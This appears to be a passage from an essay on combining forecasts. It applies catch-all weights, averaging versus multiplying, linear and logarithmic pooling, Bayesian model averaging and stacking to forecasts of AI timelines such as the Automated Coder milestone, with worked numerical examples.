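The first row shows the smallest catch-all weight that could explain the adjustment on its own. If the weight were any smaller, the forecast for 2030 would stay above 60% even if the catch-all gave no chance of an Automated Coder arriving by then. Beyond this minimum, we can't tell from his published figures whether he thinks the model has a modest chance of being badly wrong or a large chance of being slightly wrong.

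The difference would matter if there were no Automated Coder by 2030. In the 20% case, the catch-all's probability would rise to 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.4, or 40%, and the model would still be more likely. In the 50% case, it would rise to 62.5%. Forecasters who adjust a model's output could state the weight and the chances separately, so that readers would know how much a missed date should count against the model.

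Halstead was more explicit about what happens after the Automated Coder. The model simulates how long it then takes to reach an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for that period. He had reason to expect such bottlenecks because the team had only just started including the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

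Eli Lifland also moved his forecast later to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the group's earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a similar but somewhat more demanding milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks was the better forecast. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the new model has had much more testing. A record like this could guide the size of a reserve, but it is a single case, and because the milestone hasn't arrived, the adjustment is so far supported only by Lifland's own later opinion.

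Daniel Kokotajlo made almost no allowance for unknowns. He knew of no other consideration strong enough to move him far from the model, and he became slightly more confident because three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive gave similar dates. But all three feed into the same model of AI progress, so the dates could agree and still be wrong for the same reason. The fault-tree experiments are a reason to be wary of his approach, because people who can't think of anything missing tend to conclude that little is missing.

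None of these adjustments covers political surprises. The group's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out government intervention to slow it down. Suppose someone accepts Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 on that assumption, but thinks there is a 25% chance of a serious slowdown that would reduce it to 20%. That person's unconditional forecast should be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%.

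## When to average forecasts and when to multiply them

Every mixture described so far averages its components. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's Bio Anchors report in April 2020, argued that in principle she should have multiplied her distributions together instead of averaging them. Multiplying can produce a very different forecast from the same inputs.

### Roodman's objection

Roodman's first premise is that Cotra's hypotheses all measure the same thing, the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. There is only one true value, so hypotheses that give different values contradict one another. His second premise is the Bayesian rule that someone with several uncertain measurements of one value should multiply the measurements' probability distributions point by point, then rescale the result so that it totals one. Averaging the distributions wastes information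 because it ignores that they have to agree.

Suppose one method suggests that advanced AI needs about 10³⁰ computing operations, and another suggests 10³⁶, a million times as many. Each estimate is a bell curve over the exponent, with a standard deviation of 2.

If the forecaster averages the estimates with equal weights, the variance within them is 2², or 4, and the variance between them is 3², or 9. The total variance is 13, so the standard deviation is about 3.6 powers of ten.

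To multiply them, write x for the power of ten. The height of the first curve is proportional to exp(−(x − 30)²/8) and the height of the second to exp(−(x − 36)²/8). Their product is

exp(−[(x − 30)² + (x − 36)²]/8) = exp(−9/4) × exp(−(x − 33)²/4)

Rescaling removes the constant exp(−9/4). What remains is a single bell curve with a variance of 2, and so a standard deviation of 1.4.

| | Averaging | Multiplying |
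|---|---|---|
| Peaks | Near 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ | 10³³ |
| Standard deviation, in powers of ten | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Chance that 10³¹ operations are enough | 35% | 8% |
| Chance that the requirement is between 10³² and 10³⁴ | 14% | 52% |

If a company can run 10³¹ operations, the choice between the two methods changes its estimated chance of success by a factor of more than four. Roodman found it odd that the combined curve can peak in a gap where neither estimate put much probability. He explained the peak as the least unlikely value given both estimates.

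### The reply

If two equally reliable surveyors measure a field and get 30 and 36 hectares, 33 is a sensible estimate of its area. But if a seller owns one field of 30 hectares and another of 36, and you don't know which one is for sale, 33 is certainly wrong.

Defenders of Cotra's method reply that her hypotheses are competing descriptions of the first transformative system, and at most one can be right. For example, one hypothesis supposes that a neural network can learn a transformative task with feedback after short stretches of work, while another supposes that it needs much longer stretches. On this view, each weight is the probability that its hypothesis is right, so the law of total probability applies and the forecaster should average.

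Cotra's evolution hypothesis fits Roodman's premise even less well. She treated evolution's computation as a soft upper bound, rather than adjusting it for how much more efficient human engineers might be to get a best guess. Multiplying this hypothesis with the others would treat that bound as a measurement of the true value.

The reply seems right about what the hypotheses mean. But Roodman raised the mathematical point more to encourage forecasters to reconcile their frameworks than to recommend mechanical multiplication. He proposed a single framework with two levels of training. At the lower level, one network trains, or one animal learns during its life. At the upper level, researchers or evolution try out designs, and each step requires a whole round of lower-level training. His case for reconciling frameworks stands even if averaging is correct. When two hypotheses differ by a factor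 of a million, it is worth asking why, and forecasters who only have to average them may never ask.

### What each method assumes

Averaging two estimates is right if exactly one of them comes from the correct hypothesis, each is weighted by the probability that its hypothesis is correct, and the wrong estimate adds no information once we know which one is wrong.

Multiplying requires both estimates to be measurements of the same number, with accurate spreads and unrelated errors. The example gives reason to doubt this, because the difference between two such measurements would have a standard deviation of 2.8 powers of ten, and a gap of six or more would occur only about 3% of the time. The multiplied curve doesn't show this conflict, since its standard deviation would still be 1.4 if the second estimate were 10⁶⁰.

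If the errors are correlated, the second estimate adds less. A correlation of 0.5 raises the combined standard deviation from 1.4 to 1.7, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 2, the same as for one estimate alone.

A shared starting point causes a different problem. Suppose two forecasters both start from a 10% base rate, see separate evidence, and each arrive at 30%. Multiplying their probabilities and rescaling gives 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 16%, which is lower than either forecast even though both pieces of evidence made the event more likely. The mistake is to count the low base rate twice. Dividing by the starting odds once corrects it:

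(3/7 × 3/7) ÷ (1/9) = 81/49

These odds correspond to a probability of 62%. Averaging would give 30%, as if the second forecaster had learned nothing new.

Many forecasts need both operations. Suppose the 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ estimates are rival hypotheses with equal weights, and a separate experiment then suggests 10³², also with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. The forecaster should multiply each hypothesis's curve by the new evidence, which moves the centres to 10³¹ and 10³⁴ and reduces both standard deviations to 1.4 powers of ten. The result fits the lower hypothesis better, so that hypothesis's weight rises from 50% to 68%. The forecast is the average of the two revised curves, using the new weights.

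### Three methods for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone are harder to classify. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three methods to estimate how capable an AI must be to reach the milestone, then combines the results in a weighted mixture.

The first method extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that the speedup minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that engineers now work twice as fast with AI, that the doubling takes five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. This date depends heavily on the present speedup, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats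 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With his other guesses unchanged, those two values would give spring 2030 and autumn 2027.

The second method fits a curve relating AI capability to the leading AI developer's revenue, and uses a guess of how much revenue such a company would have when it reached the milestone. The third does the same with METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete.

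All three authors give the first method the most weight, because they find it easier to say what speedup an Automated Coder implies than what revenue or time horizon. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post quoted two figures for this method from Kokotajlo's forecast page: a weight of 49.9% and a median of October 2027 in the full model. That leaves about half of his weight for revenue and time horizon together.

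Averaging the three methods' forecasts can't justify the extra confidence Kokotajlo drew from their agreement, because the average of three identical distributions is the same distribution, with the same spread. Gaining confidence from agreement requires Roodman's argument that the methods are separate measurements of one thing. That argument is more plausible here than for Bio Anchors, because all three methods estimate the capability at which the same milestone arrives.

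The measurements are far from independent, though. All three methods use the same assumptions about growth in computing and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first method starts from an estimate of today's coding speedup, which also helps to calibrate the model when it runs on revenue or time horizon. Each author also chose the inputs for all three methods. Kokotajlo guessed his before anyone calculated the results, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple speedup model before choosing his speedup inputs.

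The time-horizon method's forecasts are especially sensitive to its inputs. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one input in the group's earlier model could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That input determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last, and forecasters disagree strongly about it. Because the method can give either date, its agreement with two other methods is weak confirmation.

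If three equally uncertain estimates had unrelated errors, combining them would reduce the standard deviation by 42%. With a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, the reduction would be only 7%. Kokotajlo's slight increase in confidence is therefore about what highly correlated methods could support.

New evidence soon suggested that the methods might share an error. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three authors' versions, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The estimate is loose, since METR would not be surprised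 by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But if it is roughly right, all three methods were probably too slow for the same reason, so their agreement could not have revealed the error.

The November forecast also uses multiplication. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which amounts to multiplying their model's distribution by the new evidence. The filtered model gives a median of February 2027 for a later milestone, at which AI could replace a company's human researchers. Requiring the futures to match a second estimate, that AI was making progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, moves the date later.

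### Pooling people's forecasts

In August, after their own adjustments, the three authors gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Some readers found it odd that colleagues with the same evidence still disagreed, while others preferred to see the range of views. A reader who wants a single number has to choose how to combine the forecasts.

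A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of the forecasters' probabilities. For January 2030, Lifland gives 50%, Halstead 60% and Kokotajlo just under 90%. With equal weights, and taking Kokotajlo's forecast as 89%, the linear pool is 66%.

A logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric average of the probabilities of each outcome and rescales them to sum to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1, 1.5 and about 8.1. The cube root of their product is 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 70%.

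The difference is larger for unlikely events. If two forecasters give a catastrophe a 1% and a 10% chance, the linear pool is 5.5%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and their geometric mean is

√(1/99 × 1/9) = 1/29.8

This is a probability of about 3.2%. The logarithmic pool is much more sensitive than the linear pool to how sure a sceptic is. If the first forecaster said one in a million instead of 1%, the linear pool would fall only to 5%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to about 0.03%. A forecaster who says zero forces the logarithmic pool to zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

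A logarithmic pool is milder than full multiplication because its weights add up to one. If two forecasters both say 10%, the pooled forecast is also 10%. An equally weighted logarithmic pool of the 10³⁰ and 10³⁶ estimates has one peak at 10³³, like the product, but its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1.4 for the product.

With three or more scenarios, the logarithmic pool can change a probability that all the forecasters agree on. Suppose one forecaster gives slow, steady and fast progress 10%, 80% and 10%, and another gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. The geometric averages are 28.3%, 28.3% and 10%, and rescaling them to total 100% raises fast progress to 15%. If the only options had been "fast" and "not fast", the pool would have given fast progress 10%. The linear pool gives 10% either way, so its result doesn't depend on how the survey divides up the alternatives.

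The scoring rule can also guide the choice. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) shows that for the Brier score and a large family of related scores, the linear pool is the forecast closest on average to the individual forecasts. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster very heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. For this score, the logarithmic pool is the closest forecast by the corresponding measure.

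Under the Brier score, the linear pool's penalty is also lower than the forecasters' average penalty, by an amount that depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. Forecasts of 1% and 10% are each 4.5 percentage points from their average of 5.5%, so the difference in penalty is 0.045², or about 0.002, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The pool can still do worse than the better forecaster.

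### Calibrated forecasters with an uncalibrated average

If calibrated forecasters don't always agree, any linear pool (weighted average) that gives each of them some weight is too uncertain, and so isn't calibrated itself. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2010 that averaging loses calibration for yes-or-no events, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to forecasts of quantities.

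The proof uses the probability that a forecaster had given to values no higher than the one that occurred. If growth turns out to be 2% and the forecaster had put a 30% chance on growth of 2% or less, this probability is 0.3. Over many outcomes, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. A linear pool's probability is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities, so its variance is less than 1/12 unless theirs always move together. For two equally weighted forecasters whose probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the pool's variance is 1/16. Outcomes therefore land near the middle of the pool's distribution too often, which means that its ranges are too wide.

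A yes-or-no example shows where the lost information goes. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each receive a separate clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each says 80% or 20% depending on the clue, and each is calibrated. When both say 80%, the event happens with probability

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

The linear pool gives 80% because it treats the second clue as a repetition of the first. The geometric mean of the odds also gives 80%. Multiplying the odds gives 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which corresponds to the correct probability of 94%.

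This is an argument for pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%. How far to push it depends on how much of the forecasters' information is separate. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, 80% would be right and any push would make the forecast worse. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend passing the linear pool through an adjustable curve, called a beta transformation, which can make the forecast more or less confident. Fitting the curve requires past forecasts and their outcomes.

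The advice can reverse when forecasters are overconfident. Suppose the two clues point the right way only 60% of the time, but the forecasters still say 80% or 20%. When both say 80%, the event happens 69% of the time, so the linear pool's 80% is too high and the 94% from multiplying is much worse. When the forecasters disagree, which happens 48% of the time, the pool correctly gives 50%, even though each forecaster is overconfident. Averaging removes part of the error, and pushing the result away from 50% would put it back.

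Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have done well in practice, since the forecasts people combine are often too narrow. But if every forecaster's range is too wide, the linear pool's range will be too, because the pool is always at least as spread out, relative to the outcomes, as its least spread-out component.

### Recent work and the choice of weights

Krüger adds that the linear pool's excess uncertainty depends on how much the calibrated forecasters disagree, so there is little to correct when they nearly agree. He also examines a popular alternative, which averages the forecasters' percentiles. For the dates in the table above, the pooled median would be the average of the three medians, about December 2028, and every other percentile would be averaged the same way. This method can be better calibrated than a linear pool. But like the linear pool, it fails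 a stricter test, which requires that outcomes match each stated distribution across all the occasions when it is issued.

Much of the evidence on weights comes from forecasts of single numbers. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than fifty years of this research in *Forecast combinations* and find that equal weights are hard to beat, even though more elaborate schemes should do better in theory. In M4, a large forecasting competition, a simple average came third for yearly data.

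In theory, the best weights depend on both the size of the errors and how they are correlated. Suppose one method's errors have a standard deviation of one year and another's of two years. If the errors are uncorrelated, weights of 80% and 20% minimise the variance of the combined error. If their correlation is 0.5, the better method should get all the weight. The second method then gets zero weight because it adds nothing to the first, not because it is certainly wrong. These weights are not probabilities of hypotheses, and a forecaster needs a good estimate of the correlation to use them.

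Wang and colleagues also note that combining works best when some forecasts are too high and others too low, which rarely happens because forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods. Much of AI forecasting has this problem, since groups read the same benchmark results and company disclosures. Estimating a correction for pooled long-range AI forecasts requires a record of many such forecasts and their outcomes, but few have reached their target dates. Until more do, a linear pool is the safer choice. It will be somewhat underconfident if the forecasters are calibrated, but multiplying can produce large errors if they are overconfident or share the same mistake.

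## Bayesian model averaging and stacking

A forecaster whose models have a record of past predictions can use that record to weight the models. The two main methods, Bayesian model averaging and stacking, can produce very different forecasts from the same record.

Suppose two models of AI progress each forecast whether a new system would set a record on some test in each of 100 past months. One model gave a 70% chance every month and the other gave 30%. A new system set a record in 55 of those months.

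In Bayesian model averaging, a model's weight is the probability that it is the true one. If the two models start out equally probable, each month with a record multiplies the odds on the 70% model by 7/3, and each month without one divides them by 7/3. There were ten more months with a record than without, so the odds are now (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The forecast for the next month is therefore almost exactly 70%, even though only 55% of months had a record.

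Stacking uses the weights that would have given the best forecasts. A weight of w on the 70% model gives a forecast of 0.3 + 0.4w every month. The best constant forecast for these months would have been 55%, so w is 0.625. Stacking keeps both models because one model's forecasts were too high and the other's were too low.

A forecaster could have got 55% here by counting months and ignoring both models. Stacking is more useful when the models' forecasts change from month to month.

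### What each weight means

Write y for the data, M₁, M₂ and so on for the models, and Δ for whatever the forecaster wants to predict. Bayesian model averaging gives

p(Δ|y) = Σₖ p(Δ|Mₖ, y) p(Mₖ|y)

This is the law of total probability with models as the scenarios. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

p(Mₖ|y) = p(y|Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(y|Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the model's probability before seeing the data, and the marginal likelihood, p(y|Mₖ), is the probability of the data under the model. If the model has unknown parameters, the marginal likelihood is the average probability of the data across all possible parameter values, weighted by how plausible the modeller thought each value was beforehand.

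Stacking chooses weights wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to one, that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

The symbol y₋ᵢ stands for all the data except observation i. The analyst fits each model without that observation, records the probability the model gives to the omitted observation, and repeats this for every observation. The analyst leaves observations out because a flexible model can closely fit the data used to fit it and still predict new data badly.

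Stacking dates from the 1990s, when statisticians mostly used it to combine single-number forecasts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017). The formula above uses the logarithmic score, but other proper scoring rules also work.

A stacking weight is a model's share in the best-predicting combination, not the probability that the model is right. In one example, Yao and colleagues combined eight models of whether households in Bangladesh switch away from wells contaminated with arsenic, using data on 3,020 respondents. Most of the weight went to a model with flexible curves, and 9% went to a simple model without them. The simple model is a special case of the flexible one, so if the simple model were true, the flexible one would be true as well. The two weights therefore can't be the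 probabilities of rival hypotheses. The simple model gets weight because the flexible curves fluctuate at the edge of the data, and mixing in the simple model dampens this.

### Whether the true model is on the list

Bayesian model averaging suits the M-closed case, in which one of the candidate models is true but the forecaster doesn't know which.

In the M-complete case, a true model exists but isn't on the list. The forecaster may have a fair idea of it, but uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. In the M-open case, the forecaster knows the true model isn't on the list but can't write it down, perhaps for lack of time or expertise. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, define M-open more strictly, as a problem for which nobody can even conceive of a true model.

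Long-range AI forecasting is M-open, at least in the looser sense, because nobody believes that a few equations for computing power, research effort and revenue exactly describe the process that produces AI progress. Adding a catch-all hypothesis would complete the list of models, but model averaging would then require the catch-all's likelihood, which nobody can calculate.

For cases where every model is false, Le and Clarke describe a model's starting weight as a kind of pseudo-belief, meaning the weight someone would give the model as a tool for prediction before seeing how it performs. They also prove that in the M-complete case, given enough data, the stacking weights minimise a Bayesian's expected loss. The proof doesn't extend to their version of the M-open case, because without a true model the result has nothing to converge to.

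### Eight false models

Yao and colleagues compare the two methods with a simple example. The data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models are bell curves with the same standard deviation, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. None of them matches the true curve, but those centred on 3 and 4 are the closest.

If all eight start with equal probabilities, the logarithm of the odds on model 3 over model 4 is

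½ Σᵢ [(yᵢ − 4)² − (yᵢ − 3)²] = n(3.5 − ȳ)

where ȳ is the average of the n observations. If that average is 3.4, the odds are e^(0.1n). This is about 2.7 to 1 after 10 observations, 148 to 1 after 50 and 22,000 to 1 after 100. Model 3 is slightly less wrong than model 4, and with enough data Bayesian model averaging gives it practically all the weight.

It may also favour the worse of the two models, model 4. This happens when the sample average exceeds 3.5, as it does in about 24% of samples of 50. An average of 3.6 would put the odds at 148 to 1 in favour of model 4. So two forecasters with separate samples from the same source could each be almost certain of a different false model.

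In a very large sample, stacking puts about 62% of the weight on model 3, 38% on model 4 and none on the rest. This mixture is a little too wide, with a standard deviation of 1.11, but it is much closer to the truth than either model alone. Its expected logarithmic score is about 0.01 per observation worse than the true model's, compared with 0.08 worse for model 3.

Yao and colleagues ran the experiment 500 times, and stacking predicted better than Bayesian model averaging except in extremely small samples. They also tried an older kind of stacking that uses only each model's mean. It gave a good central estimate but a broad and oddly shaped distribution, because many sets of weights produce the same mean. For example, giving about 66% to model 1 and 34% to model 8 yields a mean of 3.4, as does a mixture of models 3 and 4. Scoring models that forecast AI only on their central estimates would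 cause the same problem.

In a second set of simulations, the outcome depended on 15 factors. When each candidate model used only one factor, so that all of them were false, stacking seemed to do best even in small samples. When the true model was among the candidates, almost every method found it in large samples, but Bayesian model averaging, which was designed for this case, did not.

### When no average is right

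The models with one factor each also cannot reproduce the truth under any weighted average, because the effects of the factors add up. Le and Clarke work through a two-model case in which requiring the weights to total one makes the predictions half as large as they should be.

In AI forecasting, the true outcome could easily lie outside the range of every weighted average of the models. Suppose more computing power will raise a test score by two points and better algorithms will raise it by three. One model includes only computing power and predicts a rise of two points, while another includes only algorithms and predicts three. Every weighted average of the two predictions lies between two and three points, but the score will rise by five.

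When combining single-number forecasts, the analyst can drop the requirement that the weights sum to one. However, Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that weights without any constraint can become arbitrarily large, and that some are likely to be negative if the forecasts are highly correlated. When combining probability distributions, the analyst has to keep the constraints on the weights, because otherwise the result might not be a distribution.

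Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases, and they recommend stacking when that would take too much work. Roodman suggested a similar approach to Cotra's hypotheses, urging forecasters to reconcile their frameworks.

### Priors and duplicate models

Bayesian model averaging failed to find the true model in that simulation because of the priors on the models' parameters. A prior is the distribution a modeller gives an unknown parameter before seeing the data.

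Suppose the data show that a parameter lies between −1 and 1, and the modeller's prior was a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Raising the standard deviation to 100 would hardly affect the model's forecasts, since the data outweigh either prior. But the marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over the prior, and the wider prior puts only about a tenth as much weight on values consistent with the data, so the marginal likelihood falls by a factor of about ten. If the model and a single rival each had a probability of 50% under the narrower prior, the model's probability would drop to 9%.

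Some penalty for vagueness is fair, because a modeller who made a narrow guess and was right deserves credit. But modellers often choose a wide prior to express ignorance, and then the choice between 10 and 100 is arbitrary. Many inputs to AI forecasting models have priors like this. Two teams with the same equations and nearly the same forecasts could receive very different weights because one chose a wider prior for a parameter that nobody has measured. Stacking largely avoids this problem, since a prior affects the weights only if it changes the predictions.

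Duplicate models cause a different distortion. In the example with eight bell curves, Bayesian model averaging gives model 4 a weight of 18% after 15 observations with an average of 3.4. If an identical copy of model 4 is added and all the models again have equal prior weights, the two copies together get 31%. Five copies get 53%, so more than half the weight now goes to the worse model, although the data haven't changed. When Yao and colleagues added copies like this, the predictions from Bayesian model averaging got steadily worse, while those from stacking stayed the same apart from small numerical errors.

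This is the partition problem applied to models instead of scenarios. One remedy is to give similar models smaller starting probabilities, so that a family of near-copies counts roughly as one model. More data also help, because the data's effect on the odds grows exponentially, while including five copies of a model multiplies its odds by five regardless of the amount of data.

A simple average of models does not correct for near-duplicates. If seven of ten published AI forecasting models extrapolate the same trend in slightly different ways, that trend gets 70% of the weight, however badly it predicts.

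### How much data stacking needs

Stacking needs many predictions from each model, all with known outcomes. Suppose the true chance of a record is 50% in the earlier example, where the two models gave 70% and 30% every month. The best weight on each model is then 50%. After five months, the stacking weight on the 70% model can only be 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%, and the chance that it is 0% or 100% is 37.5%. Even after 100 months, the weight has a standard deviation of more than 12 percentage points.

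Real models also have parameters to fit. Yao and colleagues found that with fewer than five observations per parameter, their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor, which made the weights unstable.

*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) compared stacking with weights that, like those of Bayesian model averaging, are an exponential function of each model's score. Vassend simulated 1,000 problems with ten models each and between 10 and 200 observations. Stacking did substantially worse than the exponential weights in the smallest samples but better in large ones, because exponential weights tend to concentrate on one model even when a mixture would predict better.

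His results for twelve real data sets fit this pattern. Exponential weights beat every form of stacking on the two smallest sets, which had 65 and 99 observations, and came last on the largest, which had about 30,000. (Vassend writes that they beat stacking on the four smallest sets, but his table of scores shows this only for two.)

Vassend proposes a compromise. He chooses weights that predict the data well but penalises moving away from a starting set of weights that favours models that don't overfit. The evidence from the data grows with the sample but the penalty does not, so the penalty matters most when data are scarce. This method did best on nine of the twelve data sets, though usually by a small margin.

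*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies stacking to statistical models written by a language model. It builds on an existing system in which a user describes a problem in plain language, a language model writes many candidate models, and Bayesian model averaging combines them. There is no reason to expect the true model to be among the candidates.

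The team had the language model write 250 candidate programs for each of three tasks: predicting American counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. They discarded duplicates and programs that failed to run. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. Higher scores below are better.

| Task | Largest weights, model averaging | Largest weights, stacking | Test score, model averaging | Test score, stacking |
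|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 100% | 76%, 24% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 100% | 59%, 41% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 99.8% | 67%, 33% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight over two or three models but predicted no better than model averaging. For hurricanes, the model that had all the weight under model averaging wasn't among stacking's top three, but the scores were almost the same. For floods, moving 41% of the weight to a second model left the score unchanged to three decimal places, which suggests that the two models made nearly identical forecasts for the test counties. Bhide and colleagues argue that the spread-out weights represent uncertainty more faithfully. They may be right, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't establish this, and 20 counties are very few for choosing among so many models.

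### Equal weights

If there are too few data to estimate weights, a forecaster can weight every model equally. Forecasters call the surprising success of equal weights the "forecast combination puzzle". Wang and colleagues give an early example from a 1982 competition with 1,001 data series, in which a simple average outperformed the individual methods.

The usual explanation is that the best weights improve only slightly on equal weights, and errors in estimating them can lose more than that. Suppose two methods have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. The best weight on the more accurate method is 59%, which gives the combined error a variance of 0.59. Equal weights give 0.61, only 3% higher. But if the forecaster misjudges the best weight by 15 points and uses 44% or 74%, the variance rises to about 0.64, 9% above the minimum.

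Recent results on whether unequal weights beat equal ones are mixed. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network trained to combine two standard forecasting methods beat their equal average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data set. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) finds that equal weights do well on average but can do very badly in the worst case. In that study, weights inversely proportional to each method's recent error did better on both counts, though these weights were close to equal almost everywhere.

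When data are plentiful, fitted weights can clearly improve accuracy. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (Fracarolli and Riezler, 2026) used 14 models to forecast 94 measurements and treatments, such as heart rate and drug doses, for intensive care patients. The data came from five hospital databases, the smallest of which had about 97,000 time windows. Weights fitted separately for each variable reduced the squared error by 8.7% on average compared with the best single model.

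Most of that gain came from choosing the right models for each variable. An equal average of the five best models for each variable reduced the error by 7.0%, about four-fifths as much. Equal weights work best, though, for models of similar quality. When Fracarolli and Riezler added more models, one of which was better than all the others, equal weights no longer improved on the best single model, while fitted weights still did.

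Fracarolli and Riezler also have a sensible rule for variables with few observations. They blend the fitted weights with a simple set based on the models' ranking. With n observations, the fitted weights make up n/(n + 500) of the blend, which is about 95% for a variable with 10,000 observations and 4% for one with 20.

### AI has only one history

Forecasters of advanced AI would like to weight models by how well they predict events decades away, but nobody has outcomes for such forecasts. They also have only one history of AI to compare the models with, whereas a hospital can test a model on thousands of patients, and one that fails on one patient can succeed on the next.

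The obvious substitute is to fit the weights to short-range questions. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other sources. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, including questions about AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so these scores give little reason to favour either group.

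Thirty-eight questions is also a small sample, and Fracarolli and Riezler's rule would give fitted weights only 7% of the blend. The figure of 500 in the rule suits hospital data and might be wrong for AI, but the fitted weights probably deserve even less than 7%, because a model's errors on questions about one technology tend to be correlated. If AI advances faster than a model predicts, the model will be too low on many benchmarks at once. When every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, 38 questions provide about as much information about a model's average error as three unrelated questions would.

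More short-range questions would reduce this problem, but they might not help to choose between long-range models. Suppose AI capability grows exponentially without limit in one model, while in another it starts growing at the same rate but follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000 times today's level. By the time capability has grown tenfold in the first model, it has grown 9.9-fold in the second. When it has grown a millionfold in the first, it is still just under 1,000 times today's level in the second. In the early years both models would get almost the same score on every question, so almost any weights would fit the record equally well, and those a stacking program reported would reflect little more than noise.

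Short-range questions may also test the wrong thing. A model that extrapolates benchmark scores can predict next year's scores very well, but unemployment or catastrophe in 2050 also depends on adoption, regulation and how people respond, which have little effect on next year's scores.

Recent work on stacking over time deals with part of the problem. Ordinary stacking leaves out one observation and fits the models to all the others, including later ones, which is unrealistic for forecasting because a forecaster predicting 2024 has no data from 2026. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (Presicce and Banerjee, 2026) scores each model only on predictions of the next period from earlier data, and updates the weights as each period's outcomes arrive. The paper states that these weights are not probabilities that the models are true.

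They tested the method on monthly temperature, rainfall, wind and evaporation at 500 places in Europe. They fitted four models to ten years of data, 240,000 observations in all, and forecast the following two years. Compared with equal weights, the method lowered the typical error by only 0.6%, but it improved a score for the joint distribution of the forecasts by about 10%. The four models were very similar, so changing their weights had little effect.

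In simulations with nine candidate models, all the weighting methods had about the same prediction error, whether or not the true model was among them. The updated weights gave narrower and better calibrated ranges than equal weights did and, when the true model was missing, better estimates of most of the underlying quantities. When only the single best model was used, its 95% ranges almost never contained the true values of the quantities that describe how the outcomes vary together. The other methods' ranges also contained these values less than 95% of the time, but came much closer to 95%.

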